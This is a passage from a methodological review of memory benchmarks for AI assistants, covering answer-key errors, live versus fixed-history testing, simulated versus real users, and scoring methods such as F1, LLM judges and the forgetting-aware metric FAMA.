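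However, a high evidence-only score doesn't prove that the answer key is right. A typical question in this group asks which task someone took on next after finishing another. If the extract mentions only one later task, the answer seems obvious, but another group chat might show that the person did something else in between. The answer to a question with "next", "latest", "only" or "how many" depends on the whole history, so the search for conflicting segments matters more for these questions than the evidence-only run.

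The questions about durations are the most worrying, because the best of the three models got only 60% right even with the evidence. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of building a timeline from scattered remarks. They may be right, but some questions ask for a task's length in working days and others for the gap between two events, and a model that chose the wrong way of counting would fail even with perfect evidence. Checking the wrong answers could settle this. If most differ from the key by one day, or by the number of weekend days, the wording of the questions is at fault.

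A builder can apply the same method to any benchmark by sorting the questions that models fail. If at least one model answers a question correctly from the evidence, the question is probably sound. If several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the builder should check the key first. If their answers are scattered, or they say the information is missing, a person should try the question. Questions that people can answer and models can't are genuinely hard and worth keeping.

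Dropping every question that models fail can also distort later results. ConvoMem's validators were deliberately small models, including a version of Gemini Flash. Pakhomov and colleagues then used Gemini models to measure full-context reading, so the filter may have raised those scores. MemGym's filter for research questions is more worrying, because it kept only questions that yielded at least as high a score from curated notes as from the full context. The surviving questions therefore can't be used to show that notes are better than reading everything, since the filter removed the cases in which notes were worse.

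### Errors in LoCoMo's answer key

The 99 errors that penfieldlabs counted in their 2026 audit of LoCoMo affect 6.4% of the 1,540 questions. The audit also tested the LLM judge. Three of the auditors' examples correspond to checks described above:

- The answer key names a "Ferrari 488 GTB". The conversation says only "this beauty", and the caption of the picture says "a red sports car". The model's name appears in the search terms for the stock photo, which no memory system receives. A search of the text would have found this.
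- On a Thursday, a character mentions something that happened "last Saturday". The answer key gives the date of the Sunday. A program that works out dates would have found this.
- In 24 questions, the key credits a statement to the wrong speaker. ConvoMem's check that the right person says each evidence message would have found these.

A perfect system would be marked wrong on these 99 questions and score about 93.6%. A higher reported score means that the system matched some wrong reference answers or that the judge accepted answers it should have rejected. A system that scores 80% has 1,232 correct answers, and if none of them is to a faulty question, it scores 85.5% on the other 1,441. Leaving out the faulty questions can change two systems' scores by different amounts, so anyone comparing systems on LoCoMo should leave them out and see whether the ranking changes. Locomo-Plus has the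 same errors because it reuses all 1,540 questions without correcting them.

The auditors develop a memory product, so they have an interest in how people judge the existing benchmarks, but other teams had also noticed the problem. For *Mnemosyne* (2025), Jonelagadda, Hahn and colleagues read answers that the judge had marked wrong and found mistakes in the key. For example, the key lists political science, public administration or public affairs as what John's degree might be in, although he shares a certificate for a degree in graphic design in the same session. Petrov and colleagues say they had found many of the errors themselves before they read the 6.4% estimate.

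This supports the audit but doesn't provide a second count of the errors. Jonelagadda and colleagues looked at some of their own system's failures, which can reveal errors that hurt that system but is a poor way to estimate how common errors are. Their example about the degree shows the risk. They defend their system's answer, mechanical engineering, because John once worked for a mechanical engineering company, but the certificate contradicts that answer too. Spencer cites an open issue on LoCoMo's repository as corroboration, but Petrov and colleagues link to a comment there for the same 6.4%, so the issue may repeat the audit. All of these teams also build memory systems. The best reason to believe the audit is that penfieldlabs published all 99 errors and their scripts, so anyone can check them.

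The audit may also have missed questions that have correct answers not included in the key. Petrov and colleagues quote three questions from one LoCoMo conversation. The first asks what Jon and Gina have in common, and the key's answer is that they lost their jobs and started businesses. The answers to the other two give contemporary as the favourite dance style of both Jon and Gina. A system that says they both love contemporary dance has therefore answered the first question correctly, but its answer isn't in the key. *Mnemosyne* describes a similar question, where the key lists three of Caroline's personality traits and the conversations support several others. An auditor who checks only whether the key's answer is true will pass both questions.

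Mistakes like these are common in test sets. Penfieldlabs cite a 2021 study in which Northcutt and colleagues found that an average of 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used machine-learning datasets were wrong. Petrov and colleagues note a few reports of label errors in LongMemEval. A cleaned version has since been released, and its scores are not directly comparable with those from the original.

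### What a benchmark paper should report

- The number of candidate questions, and how many failed each check.
- The evidence-only score for each type of question, from at least two families of models, with the prompts.
- The number of questions that no model answered from the evidence, and what people found when they tried them.
- The score with no history for each type of question, with abstention questions listed separately.
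- For questions with several pieces of evidence, whether the builder removed them one at a time or tried every combination.
- How the builder searched the filler for contradictions, repeated evidence and answers to abstention questions, and how much of each history the search covered.
- The rules for counting days and for working out relative dates.
- How many finished samples people reviewed, whether they answered before seeing the key, how well they agreed and how many faults they found.
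- Which models wrote and checked the questions, and whether the paper also tests models from the same families.
- The version of the dataset, a public list of known errors and a way to report new ones.

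## Testing in live conversation with a simulated user

Nearly all the benchmarks described so far give the assistant a finished history. In the garden sample, one model played the user and another played the assistant. The assistant under test only reads their transcript, which contains the other model's questions and mistakes instead of its own. In a live March session, it might have asked how long the father would need help, and the user would have answered. In May it might have put the wrong date in the email, and she would have corrected it.

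Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026), in *AMEMGYM*, call tests that use a fixed history off-policy, a machine-learning term for judging a system on behaviour that isn't its own. In their alternative, AMemGym, the assistant under test talks with a language model playing the user, so each assistant produces its own history. With the same simulated people, average histories ranged from 60,000 to 140,000 tokens depending on the model, presumably because some models write much longer replies. A long-winded assistant gives itself more text to search later, and a test with a fixed history can't measure that effect.

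### How AMemGym works

Cheng and colleagues start from the questions and work backwards to the conversations. One of their simulated users hosts monthly bridge evenings, and the preparation for such a user goes as follows:

1. A program draws a profile from a collection of 100,000 invented people.
2. A model writes ten questions that this person might ask at any time in the coming months, such as how to keep the bridge evenings fresh. For each question it names the facts that the advice depends on, here the size of the group and the ages of the guests, and lists the possible values of each.
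3. A model merges overlapping facts into one list, so that "experience level" and "years of work" don't both appear.
4. A model picks starting values and changes some of them in each of ten periods, with a life event to explain each change. Younger players might join the group, for example.
5. A model writes the message that opens each session. The message asks for help with something and implies the new value along the way. If another model can't infer the value from the message, the first one rewrites it.
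6. For every combination of values, a model writes advice that suits that combination. A checking model must be able to match each piece of advice to its combination. These pieces become the options of a multiple-choice question.

GPT-4.1 then plays the simulated user in a live conversation. It sends the prepared opening message and responds to the assistant for a few more turns. The assistant answers all ten questions at the start and again after each period, and the correct options change as the user's circumstances change. With 20 users, this produces 2,200 answers.

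Cheng and colleagues also run a version of the evidence-only condition, in which they ask each question with the user's current facts written next to it. The memory score compares the two results:

memory score = (S_overall − S_random) / (S_UB − S_random),

where S_overall is the ordinary score, S_random is the score from guessing and S_UB is the score with the facts supplied. If guessing gets 20%, the assistant gets 40% and supplying the facts raises it to 85%, the memory score is 20/65, or 0.31.

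Two annotators from the team checked samples of the output and found that the opening messages conveyed the intended facts almost perfectly (99.1%) and that the simulated user rarely contradicted them later (99.2% consistency). Simulating one user costs about $0.17, compared with roughly $13 to run GPT-4.1 as the assistant.

After the opening message, the simulated user's instructions forbid it to reveal any of the tracked facts, even if the assistant asks. This keeps the test fair, since every assistant hears the same facts the same number of times. But an assistant gains nothing by asking, for example, how many people come to the bridge evenings. AMemGym tests how well an assistant copes with a history that contains its own replies, and does not measure the benefit of asking good questions.

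### Live scores and fixed scores

Cheng and colleagues compared the two methods by running the same systems live and on transcripts of GPT-4.1's conversations. All the systems in this table used GPT-4.1-mini to write answers. The default memory system extracts facts, retrieves 30 of them for each question and keeps at least four recent messages in context.

| System | Live score | Fixed score | Live rank | Fixed rank |
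|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default memory system | 0.291 | 0.253 | 1 | 4 |
| Keeps 8 recent messages | 0.278 | 0.271 | 2 | 2 |
| Retrieves 10 facts | 0.275 | 0.273 | 3 | 1 |
| Updates half as often | 0.262 | 0.229 | 4 | 7 |
| Keeps no recent messages | 0.261 | 0.262 | 5 | 3 |
| Retrieves 50 facts | 0.251 | 0.248 | 6 | 5 |
| Updates a quarter as often | 0.233 | 0.221 | 7 | 8 |
| Search over the original messages | 0.227 | 0.241 | 8 | 6 |
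| No memory system | 0.203 | 0.198 | 9 | 10 |
| Notes kept in the context window | 0.172 | 0.199 | 10 | 9 |

A developer who tuned the system on the fixed transcripts would retrieve 10 facts instead of 30, which would lower the score in live use slightly, from 0.291 to 0.275.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that fixed transcripts distort comparisons of memory systems more than comparisons of plain models. This is true of the rankings, since only two of eight plain models changed places, but the plain models' scores moved by an average of 0.018, compared with 0.014 for the memory systems in the table. The largest change was in a plain model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.269 live and 0.204 on the transcripts. The plain models changed order less mainly because their scores were further apart. Many of the smaller changes may be noise. Cheng and colleagues repeated the live test five times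 with four plain models and found standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.010, but they report no such repeats for the memory systems.

Fixed transcripts are good enough for distinguishing a strong system from a weak one, but they are a poor basis for choosing between settings that score within a few hundredths of each other.

### A matched control

AMemGym shows that live and fixed scores differ, but it can't show how much harder a task becomes when it is spread over a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) has the best design for measuring that. Its tests use single sessions, so they don't test memory between sessions, but the method would work for several.

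"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" splits a complete instruction into pieces called shards. One school maths problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The simulated user first asks only how long Jay needs to get ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages, with at most one shard per turn. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours, but the correct answer is five.

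Each task has three main versions: the original instruction, a reworded version split into pieces and given one at a time, and the same pieces given all at once as a list. The list is the control: if a model handles it but fails in conversation, the rewording didn't cause the failure.

Laban and Hayashi describe an instruction q by its main intent 𝓘 and the details that clarify it, I(q) = [𝓘, (c₁, …, c_m)]. A split version q′ = [s₁, …, s_k] is valid if it has five properties:

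- Information preservation: the pieces together contain everything the task needs, so I(q′) = I(q).
- Clear initial intent: the first piece, s₁, states the main intent.
- Order insensitivity: the other pieces can come in any order without changing what they convey.
- Maximal sharding: the instruction has as many pieces as possible, each with one detail.
- Minimal transformation: the pieces stay close to the original wording and don't simplify or interpret it.

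To check the first and third properties, they ran each instruction ten times in its original form, ten times as a list and ten times as a shuffled list. They rejected an instruction if either list version scored below 80% of the original's score, and two of the researchers reviewed the rest by hand.

The main experiment used 600 instructions for six kinds of task: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, maths, captioning tables and summarizing documents. Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models and ran every combination ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations. With the list, models kept 95% of their original score on average, partly because the filter had already removed instructions where rewording lowered scores badly. In conversation they kept only 61%, even though they could try again after each new piece and the best attempt counted on most tasks.

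GPT-4o-mini played the user, chose which piece to reveal next and reworded it to fit the conversation. Laban and Hayashi inspected about 200 conversations and found errors by the simulator or the scoring software in fewer than 5% of them. The errors disadvantaged the assistant in fewer than 2% of the conversations, so such errors can't explain a loss of this size.

### Three figures for one drop

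Later papers cite this result as a drop of 39%, 35% or 25 points, and all three figures come from the original.

The 39% is a relative loss. For each model and task, Laban and Hayashi divide the conversation score by the score with the original instructions, and these ratios average 61%. The 25 points come from the introduction, which describes a fall from 90% to 65%, or 28% in relative terms. The 90% and 65% look like rough figures, because scores with the original instructions average about 84% on the four pass-or-fail tasks and about 66% on all six.

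The 35% appears in a figure caption without an explanation. In the results table, scores on the four pass-or-fail tasks fall from about 84% to 49%, so the 35% may mean percentage points.

The 39% figure is the best documented of the three, but it averages relative losses, so a small drop from a low score counts as a large loss. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's score on summaries fell from 7.6 to 3.4 points out of 100, which enters the average as a 55% loss.

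### Aptitude and unreliability

Because each instruction ran ten times, Laban and Hayashi could also ask whether models had become worse or only less consistent. For scores S₁, …, S_N from N runs of one instruction, they define

average performance P̄ = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N,

aptitude A = 90th percentile of the scores,

unreliability U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

Moving from the original instruction to a conversation lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The best and worst runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points. Laban and Hayashi conclude that models lose little ability and mainly become less reliable.

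The definitions make that conclusion easier to reach than it sounds. On a pass-or-fail task with ten runs, a model that succeeds twice has an aptitude of 100, the same as one that succeeds every time. If a model's successes on a problem fell from nine runs to five, its aptitude would stay at 100 and its unreliability would rise from 10 to 100. The finding means that models can still solve most of the problems on a good run. A user who has the conversation once can expect only the average score, which fell a lot.

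Another of their experiments shows why live testing matters. On the four pass-or-fail tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% with the list and 59.1% in conversation. When the simulated user ended the conversation by repeating every piece in one message, the score rose only to 76.6%. Because that message contained everything in the list, the remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier conversation. That conversation included GPT-4o's own premature answers, which Laban and Hayashi found that models build on. A fixed transcript would have contained another model's answers instead.

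The loss doesn't occur in every task. GPT-4o translated a document just as well when it received two sentences at a time, since a later sentence rarely changes the translation of an earlier one. But an updated operation date, like the melting snowballs, can change an answer the assistant has already given.

### Two replies

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blame the simulated user, which adds the next detail without ever objecting to a wrong assumption. The assistant takes the lack of an objection as approval. They also argue that larger models won't solve the problem, because the user's fragments leave out information that no model can recover.

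The researchers repeated the four pass-or-fail tasks with newer models and revealed the pieces of each request in a logical order. GPT-5.2's score fell from 91% to 48.5%. (The paper gives 92.7% for the first figure, but the four task scores average 91%.) The researchers then had a second model rewrite each conversation as one complete request, following rules it had drawn from a few earlier failures. This recovered 20 to 24 points for each of three models.

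The success of the rewriting counts against the paper's theory. If a second model can recover the request from the conversation, much of the information was already there, and by the end of these simulations the user has revealed every piece. A simulated user who objects to wrong assumptions would test the explanation directly, but the paper doesn't include one. The paper's most useful result for memory research is that adding Mem0 raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%. The model still had the whole conversation in its context window, so storing the facts separately could add little.

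The second reply, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026), tests assistants that search a collection of documents before answering. Handa and Azad split 750 questions that each need several facts, and ran 1.5 million conversations with ten models and seven search methods, plus a condition without search. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. When the search used all the user's messages so far, splitting the question lowered F1 by 11.7% on average, far less than 39%.

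The list also makes it possible to divide the loss into two parts. The change in score from the original question to the list is the effect of rewording, and the change from the list to the conversation is the effect of spreading the pieces over turns. Keyword search lost 11.7 points to rewording and then regained 5.2, because each new turn gave it another chance to find the right document. HippoRAG, which searches a graph of people and things, lost only 1.4 points to rewording but another 3.4 to spreading. Scores on a memory benchmark could mix the same two effects. If an editor changes "surgery" to "op" in an evidence session, a keyword search may miss that session because of the wording rather than the number of sessions.

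One of the ten models, Gemma-4-31B, lost only 0.7 points on average, so a large loss is not inevitable, but its unreliability nearly doubled. Llama 3.3 70B beat it by 5.1 points on complete questions but only matched it in conversation. These questions have short factual answers, and Laban and Hayashi had already suggested that longer work, such as code, suffers more. Gemma may not do as well on their tasks.

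### Simulated users and real people

All these results depend on a model playing the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a test in which an assistant handles requests to an airline or a shop. The people role-played the same customers as the simulators and talked to the same assistant, GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, and reached 77.8% with the most favourable one.

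The simulators made the assistant's job easier. They tended to give their details at once and seldom showed impatience. As a simulated user, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and wrote short messages in 1%, compared with 29%.

Zhou and colleagues combine six measures of similarity into an index from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour (style, how much information each turn contains, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors), one covers the assistant's success rate, and one covers the user's ratings afterwards. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Style accounts for over 40% of that gap. For a memory benchmark, how users release information matters more than their style, and on that measure the best simulators came closer to people, scoring up to 88.9 against 97.9.

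Making simulators more human is hard. Four models that other researchers had trained to simulate users scored below most of the ordinary models. A prompt based on the study's findings made GPT-5-mini resemble people more in some ways but lowered its overall index from 70.9 to 64.6.

The choice of simulator also changes the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the assistant on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover six difficulty levels.

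The assistant succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants on tasks that it had always failed with a simulated user, and with only 39.0% on tasks that it had passed 60% of the time. The first gap is partly an artefact, because each simulated success rate comes from five runs. The assistant failed some tasks all five times through bad luck and would do better on them in any new attempt. Luck explains the second gap less well.

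The simulation was also more accurate for some groups than for others. The average gap between human and simulated success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The assistant succeeded with 50.6% of the first group and 39.4% of the second. A benchmark with one simulated user would not show these differences between groups.

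The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with a simulator. They blamed the user for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with a simulator. Real customers misunderstand instructions and leave things out, and a good assistant has to cope with that.

### How users push back

In a live memory test, an assistant will sometimes misremember, and what happens next depends on whether the user objects. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares real users' messages with ones a simulator wrote at the same point in 1,777 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. In each conversation, the user had stated an opinion or belief, and the assistant had challenged or endorsed it before the message being compared.

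Real users pushed back after 20.5% of the assistant's challenges to their claims and 8.2% of its endorsements. The main simulator, a version of GPT-6, pushed back after 27.1% of both. It reacted mostly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that a judge model considered false, the simulator objected 58% of the time, even though the claim was supposed to be its own. Real users objected 12% of the time in the same situation.

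This is evidence about one simulator more than about simulation in general. A second GPT model and two of the three Claude models that Huang tested came closer to the difference that real users show, though they objected too often overall. The result also depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, the main simulator often replied that the assistant had misread it ("I meant …"), and if all such replies count, the difference from real users disappears. Huang had a model examine 40 of these replies, and it judged about half to be disguised insistence. Counting only that share as pushback makes the difference smaller but does not remove it. Language models did all the labelling, and one of the simulators was also the judge.

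Huang's simulator objects too readily, while Liu and colleagues complain that Laban and Hayashi's never objects. The difference probably comes from the instructions, since Laban and Hayashi's simulator was told to reveal information in pieces and Huang's could write any reply. Letting the simulated user correct mistakes raises memory scores, because each correction states the fact again. The benchmark's documentation should therefore say whether corrections are allowed and include the full prompt.

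### Which conclusions survive

The safest comparisons use the same simulator on both sides. Splitting an instruction over several turns lowers most models' scores when later details change the answer. Liu and colleagues replicated this with newer models on four of the original tasks, and Handa and Azad found a smaller loss on a different kind of task. The size of the loss for real people is unknown. Laban and Hayashi expect it to be larger, because real users don't always supply everything. They cite a study in which people who had to pass on a full instruction in a chat did so only 34% of the time. But real users can object to a wrong assumption, which would make the loss smaller.

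Success rates with simulated users don't match those with people, as the gap between 63.6% and 77.8% shows. It is not yet known whether rankings of assistants match, because both τ-bench studies used a single assistant in their comparisons with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare many assistants, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking stays the same.

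How much the choice of simulator affects memory scores depends on what the simulated user controls. In AMemGym, the facts arrive in prepared messages, and replacing GPT-4.1 with DeepSeek-V3 as the user hardly changed the scores, so its recall results probably don't depend much on the simulator. When a benchmark rewards assistants for asking good questions or recovering from mistakes, its scores depend on how the user reacts, so they need to be checked with people. For long histories, the same people would have to come back over days or weeks, which none of these comparisons required.

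## Scoring the answers

Tests on fixed histories and in live conversation both produce responses that have to be marked, and a correct answer can be worded in several ways. When the garden user asks for the date of her father's operation, "26 August", "the 26th" and a full sentence about the change of date are all correct. People can mark a few hundred such responses, but a benchmark with thousands of questions needs a program or a model to do it, and each method leads to its own kinds of mistakes.

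### Word overlap

EvalScope's *LoCoMo*, a documentation page for a tool that runs benchmarks, describes LoCoMo's own scoring as rule-based F1, with a separate rule for refusals. F1 combines precision P, the share of the response's words that are also in the reference answer, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that are also in the response:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the reference answer is "26 August", four possible responses score as follows:

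| Response | P | R | F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | yes |
| Your father's operation is on 26 August | 2/7 | 1 | 0.44 | yes |
| 12 August | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | no |
| The 26th | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | yes |

The outdated date scores higher than the correct sentence. Telling the system to answer in as few words as possible helps the correct answer score higher but doesn't stop the outdated date from getting credit.

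Another cheap method accepts any response that contains the reference answer word for word. *ATANT v1.1* (Tanguturi, 2026) describes a script in Mem0's codebase that scores LoCoMo this way. If the reference were "26 August", the script would pass "either 12 August or 26 August" and fail "the 26th". In LoCoMo's largest group of questions, many references are paraphrases such as "self-care is important", which a correct response will rarely repeat exactly. Tanguturi's own system scored only 8.8% by this method (42 of 476 answers), but 96% on a benchmark that Tanguturi designed. Tanguturi concludes that the two benchmarks measure different properties. That may be true, but the system may also have answered many of the LoCoMo questions wrongly. To find out, someone would have to mark the 434 failed answers by another method.

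Many published LoCoMo scores come from an LLM judge instead. A LoCoMo score therefore means little unless the paper names the scoring method.

### A judge with a reference answer

An LLM judge reads the question, the reference answer and the response, and decides whether the response is correct. LongMemEval (Wu et al.) uses GPT-4o as the judge, with different instructions for different types of question. The judge generally marks a response wrong if it contains only part of the required answer. For durations, a count of days, weeks or months can be off by one. For knowledge updates, the judge accepts a response that includes old information, as long as the updated answer is the required one. For preferences, the response need not cover the whole rubric if it uses the user's personal information correctly.

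The rule that forgives an error of one avoids disputes over whether 12 August to 26 August is 14 days or 15, but it also passes a system that miscounts and says 13. The update rule rightly passes "the hospital moved it from 12 August to the 26th". It is less clear how the judge should score a response that only lists both dates, because it doesn't show which one the system treats as current.

### Rubrics

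A single verdict is too crude for summaries and advice. For BEAM, Tavakoli and colleagues had annotators split each ideal answer into the smallest criteria that make sense on their own. A judge then scores the model's answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the average is the answer's score.

Suppose the user with the broken ankle asks for ideas for a relaxing weekend, and the assistant suggests a film night on Saturday, a gentle stroll around the botanical garden on Sunday morning and a jigsaw in the afternoon. A short rubric might score this response as follows:

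| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests at least two specific ways to relax | 1 | there are three |
| Includes something the user can do sitting down | 1 | the film and the jigsaw |
| Suggests nothing that involves walking or long standing | 0 | the stroll |

The average is 0.67, although an assistant that had never heard of the ankle could have written the same reply. A more lenient judge might give the last criterion 0.5, since two of the three ideas are fine, which would raise the score to 0.83. The scores are high because the first two criteria reward general helpfulness, which needs no memory. The designer can fix this by giving the whole response zero if it fails the last criterion.

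The rubric still can't show whether the memory system lost the fact about the ankle or the model ignored it. *Keep It InMind* (2026) separates these two failures on 125 tasks. Each task places one personal fact in a LongMemEval history, adds 38 more sessions after it, and then asks a direct question and an indirect one. The indirect question gets two judgments, one on whether the fact was in the text that the answering model received and one on whether the response applied it. The judge for the first never sees the response, so it can't infer from a good answer that the fact was in the text.

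### The order of events

For questions about the order of events, Tavakoli and colleagues use Kendall's tau-b, which compares two rankings pair by pair. A model first matches the events in the response to those in the reference. If C pairs of events are in the same order in both lists and D pairs are in the opposite order, then

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)),

where T₁ and T₂ count the pairs tied in only the first list or only the second. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. Four events make six pairs, so a response that swaps the middle two scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

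Missing events are harder to handle. If the scorer ignores them, a response with only two of the four events, in the right order, gets full marks. If the scorer ties all missing events for last place, a response that leaves out the last two events scores 0.91 and one that leaves out the first two scores −0.55, though both omit half the events. Separately reporting the share of events mentioned would make the result easier to interpret.

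BEAM's results are another reason for caution. When the four models read as much of the conversation as they could, their average score for recalling facts fell from 0.39 at 100,000 tokens to 0.08 at ten million, while their average score for event order barely changed, from 0.19 to 0.20. None of the models could read the longest conversations in full, so the event-order score should also have fallen if it were a good measure of memory.

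### Memora: marks off for outdated facts

*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) presents Memora, a benchmark that deducts marks when a response uses facts the user has since changed or withdrawn.

Like Spencer, they start from structured facts. A simulator creates ten people with different professions and records how their preferences, activities and goals change. Language models turn each step into a conversation, and three judge models must agree that it expresses the intended change and adds nothing else. Otherwise the conversation is rewritten. About 46% of conversations passed on the first attempt. People also reviewed 5% of the conversations.

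| | Weekly | Monthly | Quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per person | 155 | 615 | 1,991 |
| Facts added, updated or deleted per person | 103 | 374 | 1,171 |
| Earlier sessions needed for an average question | 5.3 | 17.3 | 28.4 |
| Updates and deletions behind an average question | 2.7 | 8.8 | 14.8 |
| Questions | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Scoring criteria | 749 | 1,421 | 4,884 |

The users in Memora talk to their assistant about 22 times a day, whereas participants in the deployment that *MemUse* reports averaged 47 sessions in four months. So Memora is better read as a stress test than as a picture of ordinary use.

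The questions cover three tasks. In remembering, the model must recall stored information, such as the current to-do list. In reasoning, it must combine facts. For example, if a user with a weekly grocery budget of $100 has spent $45.50 and $30.25, it must work out that $24.25 is left. In recommending, it must suggest something that fits the user's present tastes, such as a comedy for someone who has grown bored of Christopher Nolan's films.

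Each question has presence criteria, for what the response should contain, and forgetting criteria, for what it should leave out. MPA is the share of presence criteria that the response meets, and FAA is the share of forgetting criteria that it meets. The forgetting-aware memory accuracy is

FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA)), where λ = N_forget / (N_presence + N_forget)

and the two N's count the criteria of each kind.

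In one published example, an academic adds three tasks to a to-do list: planning for a conference, visiting the library and preparing lecture materials. The academic later removes the first two and then asks for the list. The scoring uses one presence criterion and two forgetting criteria, so λ is 2/3.

| Tasks in the response | MPA | FAA | FAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| lecture materials | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
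| lecture materials, library | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| all three | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| library | 0 | 0.5 | 0.00 |

An ordinary recall score would give the first three responses full marks.

The penalty for listing outdated items is milder than it looks. Multiplied out, the formula subtracts one divided by the total number of criteria for each outdated item and adds one divided by the number of presence criteria, a larger amount, for each current item. Here, leaving out the lecture materials lowers the score by a full point, while mentioning the library lowers it by a third of a point. If a task is equally likely to be current or outdated, a system therefore scores higher on average by listing it.

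The wording of the criteria can also penalize good answers. The forgetting criteria in this example test whether the response mentions the deleted task. An assistant could therefore lose marks for saying something true and useful, such as "you've already been to the library" or that the operation has moved from 12 August to the 26th. LongMemEval's judge would accept the answer about the operation. Testing whether the response presents the old fact as current would avoid the problem.

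Uddin and colleagues tested four models that read as much of the history as they could fit, and six memory systems that all used GPT-4o-mini to write answers. The table gives their weekly, monthly and quarterly scores out of 100. The four models' scores are from runs without extended reasoning, which made little consistent difference.

| System | Remembering | Recommending | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
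| Qwen3-32B | 26 / 21 / 19 | 50 / 50 / 49 | 6 / 2 / 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28 / 19 / 21 | 44 / 39 / 44 | 7 / 3 / 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 20 / 21 / 17 | 45 / 46 / 53 | 7 / 4 / 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25 / 20 / 23 | 55 / 51 / 53 | 5 / 0 / 1 |
| A-Mem | 72 / 42 / 41 | 35 / 38 / 35 | 2 / 2 / 5 |
| LangMem | 71 / 42 / 39 | 49 / 44 / 34 | 30 / 14 / 11 |
| Mem0 | 40 / 21 / 20 | 53 / 36 / 38 | 16 / 0 / 2 |
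| MemoBase | 44 / 20 / 15 | 69 / 58 / 46 | 18 / 7 / 1 |
| MemoryOS | 52 / 30 / 25 | 63 / 49 / 44 | 21 / 6 / 6 |
| Nemori | 65 / 44 / 34 | 53 / 46 / 42 | 19 / 0 / 7 |

On weekly histories, every memory system remembered more than the plain models, despite using a weaker model to answer. All six scored much lower on the quarterly histories. The plain models held up best on recommendations, where a sensible guess can meet the criteria.

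With the three tasks added together, for a maximum of 300, the average deduction for outdated facts fell from 32.6 points on weekly histories to 17.8 on quarterly ones for the models in the table, but rose from 18.2 to 29.5 for memory systems. Uddin and colleagues attribute the fall to the limited context window, since a model can't repeat an old fact that was never in its context. The deduction also changed the ranking on monthly histories, where MemoryOS and A-Mem led Nemori on recall alone (113 and 112 against 105) but fell behind it after the deduction.

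The reasoning scores may be too low. Uddin and colleagues read 25 reasoning failures and found that in all 25 the system had retrieved only part of the evidence. In their example, though, the system says the user is within budget but doesn't give the amount left. If the question was only "Am I within my grocery budget?", as in the paper's illustration, that answer is correct but fails the criteria.

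*When Memory Spans Months*, from Genies, the company behind Memora, reports later runs with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5. On quarterly histories, the models scored 13 to 25 for remembering and 48 to 73 for recommending. Reasoning scores were zero in 22 of 24 runs, and Claude Fable 5 scored 10 and 5 in the other two. These runs used only one of Memora's ten people. If Memora divides its questions evenly, that person has five reasoning questions in the monthly set and ten in the quarterly set, so Fable 5's scores of 10 and 5 each amount to half a mark on one question.

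Genies also states that the strongest systems reach only the low 20s for remembering over a quarter. That is roughly true of the plain models, but A-Mem scored 41 in the original paper. The later runs included no memory systems, so they don't show how well the newer models would do with one.

### Validating a judge

The usual way to validate a judge is to compare its verdicts with people's. Wu and colleagues took 30 questions of each type, collected answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that their judge agreed with human experts on 410 of 420 verdicts, or 97.6%. Agreement was lowest on preference and abstention questions, at 27 out of 30 for one of the two models in each case. With only 30 answers per model for each question type, even perfect agreement is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

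penfieldlabs tested a judge with answers designed to fool it. For all 1,540 LoCoMo questions outside the adversarial category, they generated answers that were on the right topic but deliberately wrong, and scored them with GPT-4o-mini and the prompts from published evaluations. The judge accepted 62.81% of these answers. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but mostly passed vague answers that contained none of the required details.

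Suppose a system answers half the questions correctly and the other half vaguely, and the judge accepts every correct answer. The reported score is

50% + 50% × 0.6281 ≈ 81%.

A second system that also gets half the questions right, but gives specific wrong answers to the rest, scores about 50% + 50% × 0.11, or 56%. The two systems are equally accurate, yet the vague one scores 26 points higher. This matters for memory systems because a weak search often finds the right conversation but not the detail needed, and a model given that material tends to answer vaguely.

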